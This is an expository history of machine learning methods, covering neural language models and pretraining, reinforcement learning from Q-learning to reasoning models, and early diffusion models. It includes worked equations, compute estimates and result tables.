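The LSTM translators of 2014 predicted each French word from the words before it. A language model is a program that predicts the next word of any text. Speech recognisers and translation programs had used language models for decades to choose between candidate sentences. Neural language models date from 2003 and became broadly useful in 2018, when networks pretrained on general text began to beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

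Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Formally, it is the geometric average of 1/P, where P is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. If the model gave three such words probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4, its perplexity is (2 × 8 × 4)^(1/3) = 4.

For most of this period the standard language model was the n-gram model, a table of word-sequence counts. A four-gram model takes the last three words and looks up what followed them in its training text. *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* (Franz and Brants, 2006) gives examples from a trillion words of web pages. "Serve as the" was followed by "initial" 5,331 times, "inspiration" 1,390 times and "incubator" 99 times. If the last three words never occurred together in the training text, the model drops the earliest one and looks up the remaining two.

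### The 2003 model

A table of word-sequence counts treats every word as unrelated to every other, so counting "The cat is walking in the bedroom" doesn't raise the probability of a sentence about a dog running in a room. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) gave each word a vector, a list of up to 100 numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so training on a sentence about cats also raises the probability of the matching sentence about dogs. MIT FutureTech traces neural next-word prediction back to Jeffrey Elman in 1990, but Elman used artificial sentences with a vocabulary of 29 words.

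The network lays the vectors of the last five words end to end, which gives a list x of 500 numbers, and computes

a = tanh(Hx + d), y = Ua + Wx + b

where H, U and W are tables of weights and b and d are lists of constants. The hidden layer a has 60 units, and y has one score for every word in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(word i) = e^(yᵢ) / (e^(y₁) + e^(y₂) + …)

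The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the network has to compute every word's score to get the probability of a single word, whereas an n-gram model only has to look up a few numbers. The hidden layer took 60 × 501 = 30,060 operations per prediction. With a vocabulary of 17,964 words, the output layer took 17,964 × 561, or about 10.1 million, which was 99.7% of the total.

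Bengio's group trained the network on 14 million words of Associated Press news. Five passes through the text took about three weeks on 40 processors. Assuming six operations per weight for each training word, training took roughly 4.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about 1% of the compute used for AlexNet. The network reached a perplexity of 109, against 117 for the best n-gram model. On the Brown corpus, with only 800,000 words of training text, the network scored 252 and the best n-gram model 312. Both network scores come from averaging its predictions with those of an n-gram model, which always improved on the network alone.

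### Why counting words won

The network's perplexity was 19% lower than the n-gram model's on the small corpus and 7% lower on the larger one. (The group reports 24% and 8%, calculated as percentages of the network's perplexity.) A reader in 2003 could reasonably have expected this advantage to vanish with more text. Joshua Goodman's *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* had found that the gains from refining n-gram models also shrank as the training text grew. Together, the refinements cut perplexity by up to 50% with 100,000 words and by 41% with 284 million.

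Google's translation team was meanwhile getting large improvements just by adding training text. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, describe a 2005 talk in which Google's Franz Och showed translation quality rising by about the same amount with each doubling of the training text. One of them was there and remembers that the audience was visibly shaken. Brants and Xu (2009), in *Distributed Language Models*, still found nearly constant gains with each doubling at two trillion words.

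*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) introduced Stupid Backoff, a method that needed little enough computation to make n-gram counting practical on very large amounts of text. It scores a word by how often it followed the given context, as a share of everything that followed that context, and multiplies the score by 0.4 each time it has to shorten the context. The scores are not probabilities, because they do not add up to 1, but they are good enough for ranking translations. Heafield, Pouzyrevsky and colleagues report in *Scalable Modified Kneser-Ney Language Model Estimation* that Google's team scaled this method to 1.8 trillion words. By comparison, training a more careful kind of n-gram model on 31 billion words took 400 machines two days.

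At the speed of the 2003 run, the neural network would have needed about two and a half years on 400 processors for one pass through those 31 billion words, and nearly 150 years for one pass through 1.8 trillion. The n-gram model could therefore use over 100,000 times as much text as the network had, and the network's 7% advantage on equal text could not make up for that.

### Cheaper outputs and recurrent networks

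Much of the network's computation came from its design, which used the table W to connect the word vectors directly to the outputs. These connections account for 500 of the 561 operations per output word, but Bengio's group could not tell whether they helped. On the Brown corpus, a network without them needed twice as many training passes but reached a slightly lower perplexity. Dropping them from the news network would have cut the computation for each prediction to about a ninth.

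The group also knew how to reduce the computation in the softmax. With the vocabulary sorted into 134 classes of about 134 words, the network can predict the class first and then the word within it, which takes 268 scores instead of 17,964. A tree of two-way choices needs only about 14. Importance sampling estimates the gradient from a small sample of wrong words, and the group reported in 2003 that this made training 100 times faster on a variant of their network. *A Fast and Simple Algorithm for Training Neural Probabilistic Language Models* (2012) also cuts the computation, using noise-contrastive estimation, which trains the network to tell the real next word from random ones.

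With a hundredfold reduction in computation, 400 processors would have taken nine days to complete the pass through 31 billion words, assuming the work divided evenly. So Google could have run it in 2007. But a network with 60 hidden units would probably have gained little from that much text, and a larger one would have needed more computation.

*Recurrent neural network based language model* (Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues, 2010) replaced the five-word window with a recurrent network. Training on the Brown corpus took about six hours. For similar data and network size, the paper cites 113 days for Bengio's basic program and 26 hours with importance sampling. Contrary to the earlier trend, adding the neural network to an n-gram model helped more when there was more training text. It cut perplexity by 19% with 200,000 words and by 29% with 6.4 million, though the network trained on more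 text also had more hidden units. The shrinking advantage of 2003 may therefore have come from a network that was too small or had trained too briefly.

Mikolov and colleagues trained a neural network on 5.4 million words of conversation and tested it in a speech recogniser on recorded meetings. The recogniser got 24.2% of words wrong with the network, compared with 25.7% with an n-gram model trained on the same text and 24.1% with an n-gram model trained on more than 1.3 billion words. The team used so little text for the network because training on more took too long.

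In 2014 Jacob Devlin and colleagues built the 2003 design into a translation program and won a best paper award. Saphra and colleagues see this as a turning point in translation researchers' attitude toward neural methods. If it counts as the payoff, the lag was 11 years instead of 15.

By then, researchers could compare methods on a larger shared text. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013) argues that language models have to work on large datasets to matter for speech recognition and translation. *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* (Chelba, 2017) lists a perplexity of 67.6 on it for a good five-gram model and 51.3 for a recurrent network combined with n-gram features. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues lowered the best single-model perplexity to 30.0, using large LSTM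 networks with a twentieth as many weights as that recurrent model.

Most of the benefit came from longer contexts. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) limited an LSTM to a fixed number of preceding words on the same benchmark. With four words, the LSTM scored 70, no better than counting. It scored 49 with 12 words and 48 with all the preceding words in the sentence. A count table cannot use 12 words of context, because most sequences that long occur only once.

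### Reusing what a language model learns

A table of word counts is of little use except for predicting words, but a neural language model also has vectors and hidden layers that other programs can reuse. Researchers began by reusing the vectors. In 2008 Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston shared them between a language model and several other tasks. In 2013 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, which removes the hidden layer and trains vectors only to distinguish a word's real neighbours from random words. With vectors of 300 numbers, comparing a word with one real neighbour and five random words takes about 1,800 multiplications, so a program could process 1.6 billion words in under a day. The vectors became standard in language software, but each program still had to learn everything beyond them from its own labelled examples.

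Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, trained an LSTM to predict the next word and then continued training the whole network on a labelled task. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, an LSTM with random starting weights had an error rate of 13.5%. Starting from word2vec vectors lowered it to 10.0%, and starting from the full language model lowered it to 7.6%. Simple classifiers that counted words and word pairs had error rates of about 9% to 12%, so pretraining the full network took the LSTM from worse than these classifiers to better.

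Few researchers adopted pretraining at first. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) used it with a single-layer LSTM of 1,024 units and found it very effective on every dataset tested. But *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) still described such studies as rare, and noted that recent speech recognisers had done without pretraining. The layer-by-layer pretraining of 2006 had also fallen out of use, and many researchers may have assumed that pretraining for language would too.

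### The Transformer

In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the Transformer, which drops recurrence and relies on attention. Each layer multiplies the vector of every word i by three learned tables to get a query q(i), a key k(i) and a value v(i). It compares the query with the keys of all the words,

score(i, j) = q(i)·k(j)/√d

where d is the length of a key. A softmax turns the scores into weights α, and the output for word i is α₁v(1) + α₂v(2) + …. Scores of 2, 0 and 1, for example, give weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Each layer makes several such comparisons side by side and then runs every word's result through a small ordinary network, with residual connections around both steps. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the program adds a code for the position to each word's vector. In a language model, it also blocks attention to later words, which would give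 away the answer.

Unlike an LSTM, a Transformer layer can process all the words of a training text at once, and any word can draw directly on any earlier one. But the number of comparisons between words grows with the square of the text's length. On English-French translation, the Transformer scored 41.8 on BLEU after training for three and a half days on eight GPUs.

Four pretrained models followed in 2018.

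| Model | Network | Pretraining text | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULMFiT, January | LSTM | 103 million words of Wikipedia | A careful recipe for adapting the whole network |
| ELMo, February | Two LSTM models, one in each direction | About 1 billion words of news | Word vectors that depend on the sentence |
| GPT, June | Transformer | About 7,000 books | One network for many tasks, with few changes for each |
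| BERT, October | Transformer | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia | Context from both sides of a word |

On one task, ULMFiT with 100 labelled examples matched a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many. GPT set records on nine of the twelve tasks it was tested on, and BERT set records on eleven tasks. BERT was pretrained to predict hidden words within a text, so next-word prediction was one of several good pretraining tasks. ULMFiT and ELMo worked without a Transformer, so researchers could have discovered the value of pretraining before 2017, when the Transformer was introduced.

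### The 2003 network with modern parts

In *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, Sun and Iyyer (2021) tested how well the 2003 design could perform without attention. Their version joins the vectors of the last 15 words with five learned weighted averages of the vectors of earlier words, then passes the result through 16 layers. It also uses residual connections, layer normalization (a relative of batch normalization), dropout, rectifiers, Adam and a softmax that needs less computation. They trained it on the same Wikipedia text as ULMFiT.

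| Network | Weights | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 design, original size | 32 million | 216.0 |
| 2003 design, enlarged | 221 million | 128.2 |
| Modernised, one layer | 123 million | 52.8 |
| Modernised, 4 layers | 128 million | 38.3 |
| Modernised, 16 layers | 148 million | 31.7 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 148 million | 25.0 |

Perplexity falls by a factor of 8.6 from top to bottom. Enlarging the old network reduces it by a factor of 1.7, the refinements and longer context together by 2.4, the extra layers by 1.7 and the Transformer by 1.3. These factors depend on the order of the changes. The 16-layer network had a perplexity of 660 without residual connections, far worse than the original network, and 418.5 with plain gradient descent instead of Adam.

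The remaining gap comes from how the two networks handle distant words. When Sun and Iyyer limited both to fewer than 20 words of context, the modernised network beat the Transformer. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess a last word that is predictable only from a long passage, the modernised network got 0.4% right and the Transformer 30.6%. On ordinary passages the scores were 30.5% and 35.8%. Averaging distant words evidently loses detail that attention can pick out. When trained on only two million words, the two networks were nearly level, with perplexities of 120.5 and 117.6, so a small trial could easily have missed the Transformer's advantage.

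Sun and Iyyer blame hardware for the original five-word window, but this is doubtful because, without the direct connections to the outputs, each extra word of context would have added only 6,000 operations to a total of about 1.1 million. Hardware would have been an obstacle to training the full 16-layer version, which by a rough count takes 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about eight years on Bengio's 40 processors.

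### Could pretraining have come in 2003?

An LSTM of 1,024 units, the size that worked in 2016, has about 5.2 million weights if it uses 256-number word vectors, not counting the vectors themselves or the output layer. With a tree-shaped output layer, training it for ten passes through Bengio's 14 million words would have taken 4.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, almost exactly the compute of the 2003 run. The cluster would have been less efficient, because Bengio's group had split the large output layer across processors, and most of an LSTM's computation is in other layers. A network of 256 units would have needed a tenth of the compute, or about three months on one processor. So a laboratory in 2003 could have tested whether a pretrained language model helps to classify texts, and might well have seen a benefit.

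Showing that one pretrained network helps with nearly everything would have been much harder. ULMFiT's network has about 20 million weights outside its word vectors. With an output layer that needs little computation, ten passes through its Wikipedia text would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 20 months on the 40 processors. Google could have spared the machines a few years later, but its language modellers had good reason to prefer models based on word counts.

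From 2012, compute was no longer an obstacle. ULMFiT's pretraining takes about a quarter of AlexNet's compute, Wikipedia was free to download, and dropout was available. The six-year gap between AlexNet and ULMFiT therefore arose mostly because few people tried pretraining a language model and adapting it to other tasks, although working out how to adapt it also took some time. Language modellers competed on perplexity and speech recognition errors, so they had little reason to test their networks on classifying film reviews.

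GPT depended on recent hardware as well as the Transformer. OpenAI estimated GPT's training compute at 0.96 petaflop-days, or 8.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That much computation would have taken more than two and a half years on AlexNet's two gaming cards and about 1,100 years on Bengio's 40 processors.

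## Reinforcement learning, from Q-learning to reasoning models

Reinforcement learning is for tasks where the right answers aren't available to learn from. A language model can learn from text that already contains the right next word, but a backgammon player finds out after fifty or so moves only who has won, not which moves decided the game. Two of the main reinforcement learning methods, Q-learning and policy gradients, date from 1989 and 1992. Q-learning succeeded on video games in 2015, and policy gradients succeeded in 2024 and 2025, when companies used them to train language models to reason.

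### Reward, value and policy

In reinforcement learning, a program observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a probability for each one. The value of a situation is the total reward the program can expect from there on, with later rewards usually counting for less.

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in a Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). The program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in situation s, and after every action it applies

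Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The step size is α, and γ is a discount just below 1. Suppose that the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1 and the best estimate in the next situation is 5. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 2.35.

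Policy gradients adjust the policy directly. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave a family of such methods the name REINFORCE. The basic rule changes each weight θ by

α(R − b) × the gradient of log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, R is the reward and b is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. Take a policy that chooses action A with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) and action B otherwise, starting from θ = 0. A earns 1 and B earns nothing. The gradient of log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With α = 0.2 and no baseline, trying A raises θ by 0.1, which makes A 52.5% likely, while trying B changes nothing. With a baseline of 0.5, either action raises θ by 0.05. The average change is the same, but it no longer depends on luck.

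The 1992 issue of the journal *Machine Learning* that included Williams's paper contained much of what the field later needed. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that the method's estimates converge to the right values, provided that the program stores them in a table and keeps trying every action in every situation. Long-Ji Lin described experience replay, and Gerald Tesauro of IBM reported on a program that had taught itself backgammon. Richard Sutton, who introduced the issue, considered Q-learning the field's best understood and most widely used method. Watkins had by then left active research to work for hedge funds. He recalls in *Turing Award 2025* that Sutton and Andrew Barto had for a time mailed photocopies of his unpublished thesis to anyone in the United States who asked.

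### TD-Gammon

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a network that estimated the outcome of a game from the board position. The program played both sides, scoring every legal move, about 20 per dice roll, and choosing the best one. After each move, it adjusted its estimate for the previous position towards its estimate for the new one, and adjusted its estimates for earlier positions by smaller amounts. At the end of the game, it used the actual result instead of a new estimate.

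The network started with random weights, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves. After 200,000 games, with 40 hidden units and no information beyond the positions of the checkers, it matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Adding Neurogammon's hand-designed features made it much stronger. According to MIT's *TD-Gammon* slide, the program trained on 1.5 million games. In its last reported test, it lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games. Because of its analysis, tournament players also abandoned an opening move that experts had favoured for 30 years.

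Little of this needed a fast computer. The 200,000 games required roughly 4 × 10¹² FLOP, which would have taken the 1990 desktop used in earlier estimates about two weeks. Tesauro had an IBM RS/6000 workstation, according to Tech Monitor.

*DQN and Atari Games* (Parr, 2025) reports that for 20 years many people tried to repeat the success on other problems, but often ended up with bad policies or with weights that grew without limit. Most researchers fell back on linear formulas with carefully chosen features.

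Part of the explanation is that backgammon is unusually easy to learn by self-play. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, trained a similar network without gradients. They added random noise to the weights, let the altered network play the current champion, and moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards any challenger that won. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against a moderately good program. This was far below TD-Gammon's level, so temporal-difference learning still mattered. But such a crude method would fail on most problems of the same size.

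Tesauro gave several reasons why backgammon was suitable. The dice force a program that plays itself to reach many kinds of position, and they make the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next. Even random play eventually finishes a game. Simple rules such as "exposed checkers are bad" are enough to beat a human beginner, and the network learned these first. He expected chess and Go to be harder in most of these respects.

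### Why the estimates ran away

In *Lecture 6* of a Stanford course, Brunskill (2022) attributes the instability to combining three practices: replacing the table with a formula or network, using the program's own estimates as training targets, and learning about one policy from experience gathered by another.

The problem appears even in a network with a single weight, w. Suppose its estimates are w for the value of one situation and 2w for the next, and γ is 0.9. No action ever earns a reward, so the correct weight is 0. If w is 1, the first situation has an estimate of 1 and a target of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so training raises w. But raising w also raises the target. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, and after 100 updates w is about 2,200. A table would store the two estimates separately, so raising one would not change the other.

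Training on the second situation fixes this. If the game ends there, the target is 0, and one update takes w from 1 to 0.6, which more than undoes six updates on the first situation. TD-Gammon trained on whole games in the order it played them, so updates on later positions kept correcting the errors from updates on earlier ones. A program that trains on an unbalanced selection of situations can't rely on these corrections.

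### The deep Q-network

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), researchers at DeepMind, a London company that Google bought the next year, tested what modern networks and two decades of better hardware could add to TD-Gammon's approach. Their deep Q-network was a convolutional network that received the last four screen images of a video game and estimated a Q value for each of up to 18 joystick and button positions. The reward was the change in the score.

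Two refinements kept the training stable. Experience replay, Lin's idea, stores past actions and their results in a memory and trains the network on random samples from it. As *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) explains, this breaks up long runs of similar examples and lets the program learn from a rare event more than once. The target network, which DeepMind added in the 2015 version, is a second copy of the network that calculates the targets. It stays fixed for thousands of updates, and then the program copies the current weights into it. In the one-weight example, a frozen target of 1.8 would let w rise only to 1.8 until the next copy. This would slow the growth but not stop it, whereas also training on the second situation would stop it.

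The 2015 version reached human level on 29 games, by Edge's count. DeepMind also trained it on five games with each refinement switched on or off, and tried a linear formula in place of the deep network. The table gives average scores.

| Game | Linear, both refinements | Deep, neither | Deep, target network only | Deep, replay only | Deep, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
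| Enduro | 62 | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 2,345 | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 656 | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 301 | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay helped more than the target network on every game except Seaquest. Brunskill's lecture compares the linear version with the deep network and remarks that a deep network alone sometimes hurt performance, but the comparison is unfair to the deep network because only the linear version had replay and a target network. Breakout is the clearest case in this history of two ingredients that are nearly worthless apart. The two refinements without a deep network scored 3, the deep network without the refinements also scored 3, and together they scored 317.

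The four deep versions used the same network and about the same amount of calculation, so the rise from 3 to 317 came from better knowledge alone. The deep network did need compute. By a rough count, full training on one game took 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about 7,000 times as much as TD-Gammon's 200,000 games but only a sixteenth of AlexNet's total. Each run in the table was a fifth as long as full training, and would have taken almost 50 years on the 1990 desktop but about four weeks on a single processor from 2005. The replay memory held a million screen images, or about 7 gigabytes, which would have exceeded a typical 2005 desktop's working memory but fitted on its hard disk.

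Slow machines therefore explain roughly the first 16 years of Q-learning's 26-year lag. In the last ten, a laboratory could have trained such a network if it had known which parts to combine and had thought the attempt worthwhile. After two decades of diverging weights, it had little reason to think so. Experiments were also still slow. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) reports that training on one game took three days with new code and ten and a half days with the original.

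The two refinements made divergence rarer, but Parr notes that the method still has no guarantee of stability. Choosing the most informative memories instead of random ones improved the results on 41 of 49 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, devotes a chapter to later fixes, including one that stops the network from overestimating its Q values.

### Depth arrives in 2025

Residual connections had made networks of a hundred layers trainable by 2015, but most reinforcement learning papers kept using two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang and Bortkiewicz, 2025) tried up to 1,024. Its simulated robots had to learn to reach a commanded position or move an object there, without rewards or demonstrations. Deeper networks improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task, and some of the robots learned new kinds of movement.

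The gain applies to one algorithm, which learns to distinguish situations that follow from an action from those that don't. This is closer to image classification than to Q-learning, whose targets change during training and may not support so many layers. Some reinforcement learning systems had already used deep networks, including AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program whose residual networks had dozens of layers. But researchers in robot control took about ten years to adopt this refinement from image recognition, though anyone could have copied it.

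### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. It used convolutional networks, a policy gradient method like Williams's, a value network trained on self-play, and a 2006 method for searching ahead by sampling possible continuations. Nearly all of these parts were old, but DeepMind combined them at a new scale. The main multi-machine version in DeepMind's paper ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics cards.

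AlphaGo's policy network learned to imitate human moves from about 30 million positions before it began improving by playing itself. AlphaGo Zero later managed without the human games, but every game of Go has a winner, so even random play earns some rewards, while random attempts at language tasks rarely earn any.

### From policy gradients to reasoning models

A language model's policy is the probability it assigns to each possible next token, and REINFORCE can treat the whole answer as one action. But a network with random weights almost never produces a good answer. If it picks from 32,000 tokens at random, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10⁴⁵. Virtually every attempt earns zero reward, so the policy doesn't improve.

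Pretraining removes this obstacle by narrowing the model's choices. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found that after the first token of an answer, their pretrained model put about 60% of the probability on a single token and over 90% on the 16 most likely. They argue that REINFORCE had failed on text because models started from random or weak initializations, and that a strong starting model also makes most later additions to policy gradients unnecessary.

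Their main comparison was with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a 2017 method that limits the size of each policy change and trains a second network to estimate values. They also tested RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE that samples several answers to each question. Each answer's baseline is the average reward of the others. If one of four answers earns 1 and the rest earn 0, subtracting the baseline gives 1 − 0 = 1 for the good answer and 0 − 1/3 = −1/3 for each bad one. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose a model's output over a reference text.

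| Method | Summaries, Pythia model | Chat, Pythia model | Chat, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| REINFORCE with average reward as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO with four answers | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

Answer length may explain part of the largest gap. On the chat task, the Llama model trained with PPO wrote answers of about 17 tokens, against 61 with RLOO, and a judge rating helpfulness may well prefer the longer ones. But a separate test supports the explanation. PPO has a setting that reduces random variation at the expense of more systematic error, and PPO earned the most reward when Ahmadian and colleagues did not use it to reduce variation at all.

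These rewards came from a model of human preferences, which gives every answer some score. In mathematics, though, an answer is either right or wrong. If all four answers are wrong, RLOO's corrections are all zero, so the model being trained has to get some answers right before it can improve.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, but published few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in January 2025. Its experimental model R1-Zero started from a pretrained model and received rewards only for correct final answers and for following a format. The algorithm, like RLOO, compares each answer with others to the same question and needs no value network. Training raised the model's first-attempt success rate on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition from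 15.6% to 71.0%. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, so there is nearly always a correct answer to reinforce.

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University took this argument further in 2025. They found that reasoning models solved more problems than their pretrained base models when given one attempt at each, but that the base models solved as many or more when given hundreds. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly raised the success rate on problems the base models could already solve occasionally. The result covers the models and training runs of that time, and longer training might add abilities that the base models lacked.

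The 32-year delay for policy gradients was therefore mainly due to the lack of a model that could already solve some hard problems, and training one took enormous compute. Pretraining DeepSeek's base model required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven million times AlexNet's total. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours for pretraining and about 100,000 for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. Google's Minerva could already answer about a third of a set of competition-style mathematics problems at the first attempt in June 2022, so a well-funded laboratory could probably have begun this kind of reinforcement learning about two years before o1 appeared.

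## Diffusion models, from 2015 to 2020

Diffusion models appeared in 2015, but the network that made them competitive came in 2020. Training it took about a millionth of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek's base model, and a researcher with a few gaming cards could have done it in 2015. In the intervening years, researchers changed the training objective and the design of the network. Diffusion models are therefore the clearest case of a lag that ended with a reformulation, which restates a method's objective or parameters so that the same idea works much better.

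### Adding noise and removing it

A drop of ink in a glass of water spreads until the water is evenly pale. Over a very short time, each small movement of the ink has a reverse with the same mathematical form, even though the whole process looks irreversible. A diffusion model applies this idea to images. During training, a program adds noise to an image in small steps until the image is destroyed, and a network learns to undo one step.

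With brightness values scaled to run from −1 to 1, one step is

x(t) = √(1 − β(t))·x(t−1) + √β(t)·ε

where ε is fresh random noise from a bell curve with a variance of 1, and β(t) is a small number that sets how much noise the step adds. The first factor shrinks the image slightly so that the total variance stays at about 1. Adding up many bell-curve noises gives another bell curve, so a program can jump straight to any step:

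x(t) = √a(t)·x(0) + √(1 − a(t))·ε, with a(t) = (1 − β(1))(1 − β(2))…(1 − β(t))

If a pixel has brightness 0.8 and β is 0.1 at every step, then after three steps a is 0.9³ = 0.729. The original brightness contributes √0.729 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the noise has a typical size of √0.271 = 0.52.

Real models use many smaller steps. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) increased β evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps.

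| Steps | Factor on the original image | Typical size of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.00 |

After the last step, almost nothing of the image is left. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network 1,000 times, removing a little noise each time.

### The 2015 model

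In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues wanted a flexible model that still let them calculate the probability it assigned to any given image. Their network took in x(t) and predicted the centre and spread of a bell curve for each pixel of x(t−1). They also trained the noise schedule β, and most of their image models already had 1,000 steps.

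The training objective was the log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to real images. This is too hard to calculate directly, so training maximised a lower bound on it. For each step, the bound contains a term that measures how far the network's bell curve is from the correct one. If both curves have the same fixed variance σ², the mismatch is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ².

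The results were respectable by this standard. On handwritten digits the model scored 317 bits, below a generative adversarial network's 325 but above the next best method's 309. On "dead leaves", artificial pictures of overlapping circles, it scored 1.49 bits per pixel, beating the previous record of 1.24. It could also fill in a missing square in a photograph of tree bark.

Kowatek's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* reports that the pictures made by early diffusion models looked worse than those of adversarial networks and took too long to generate. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein remembered squinting at a coloured blob and thinking that it might be a truck.

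A model's likelihood can improve without its images looking any better. An earlier version of the 2015 paper had reported a higher likelihood on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, because the model had learned that brightness values come in 256 whole-number levels, a regularity no viewer could see in a picture.

### Score matching

A separate group of researchers reached nearly the same method from statistics. Many models give the relative probability of two images but not the absolute probability, which requires dividing by a constant Z that nobody can calculate. In *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching* (2005), Hyvärinen avoided Z by working with the score, the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the data x. Since log Z is the same for every x, it drops out of the gradient. The score points from an unlikely image towards more likely ones.

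Score matching trains a model's score ψ to agree with the score of the data. Nobody knows the data's score, but Aapo Hyvärinen proved that minimising the average of

Σ [∂ψᵢ/∂xᵢ + ½ψᵢ²]

over the training examples has the same effect, where the sum runs over the numbers in x. Suppose the data have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and the model's score is −mx. The average is −m + 2m², which is lowest at m = 1/4, and −x/4 is indeed the score of a bell curve with a variance of 4.

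The derivatives in the first term are slow to compute because a deep network requires roughly one extra backward pass for each input number, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture. Hyvärinen's largest test used patches of 8 by 8 pixels.

In 2011 Pascal Vincent found a way to avoid these derivatives. His method adds noise of size σ to a clean example x, giving x̃ = x + σε, and trains the network towards the target

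−(x̃ − x)/σ² = −ε/σ

Suppose a clean pixel is 0.5, σ is 0.2 and the random draw ε is 1.5. The noisy pixel is 0.8, and the target is −0.3/0.04 = −7.5, which equals −ε/σ. Because the target is the noise multiplied by a known number, −1/σ, a network that predicts the noise also estimates the score. The network's only input is the noisy image, which could have come from many combinations of clean image and noise. Its best prediction is the average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, and Vincent showed that this average gives the true score of the noisy images. In a diffusion model, the score is −ε/√(1 − a(t)), where ε is now the predicted noise.

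Vincent's result connected score matching to denoising autoencoders, which are related to the networks used for pretraining after 2006. As *Perspectives on diffusion* (2023) points out, researchers usually trained denoising autoencoders at a single noise level, whereas a diffusion model has to handle every level and receives the level as an extra input.

*Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (Song and Ermon, 2019) showed why a single noise strength is not enough. Real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and a network never learns reliable scores for the empty regions. Scores also carry little information about how much of the data lies in each cluster. In a toy dataset with 20% of the points in one cluster and 80% in another, following the exact scores produced the clusters in the wrong proportions. Strong noise solves both problems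 by spreading the clusters until they overlap, but the resulting images are noisy.

They therefore trained one network on ten noise levels. To generate an image, the program repeatedly applied

x ← x + (s/2)·score + √s·z

where s is a step size and z is fresh noise, with 100 steps at each level from the strongest noise to the weakest. A comparison network trained only on the weakest noise failed to produce reasonable images. On CIFAR-10 the full method achieved an Inception score of 8.87, slightly above the previous record of 8.80 for models that do not use class labels. This score uses an image classifier to check whether pictures look like recognisable objects and cover many classes, and higher is better. Training used two graphics cards.

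### Predicting the noise

Ho and his colleagues brought the two lines of work together. They kept the 2015 process but asked the network for the noise ε instead of the centre of the previous step. Either answer gives the other, because the centre is

(x(t) − β(t)·ε/√(1 − a(t)))/√(1 − β(t))

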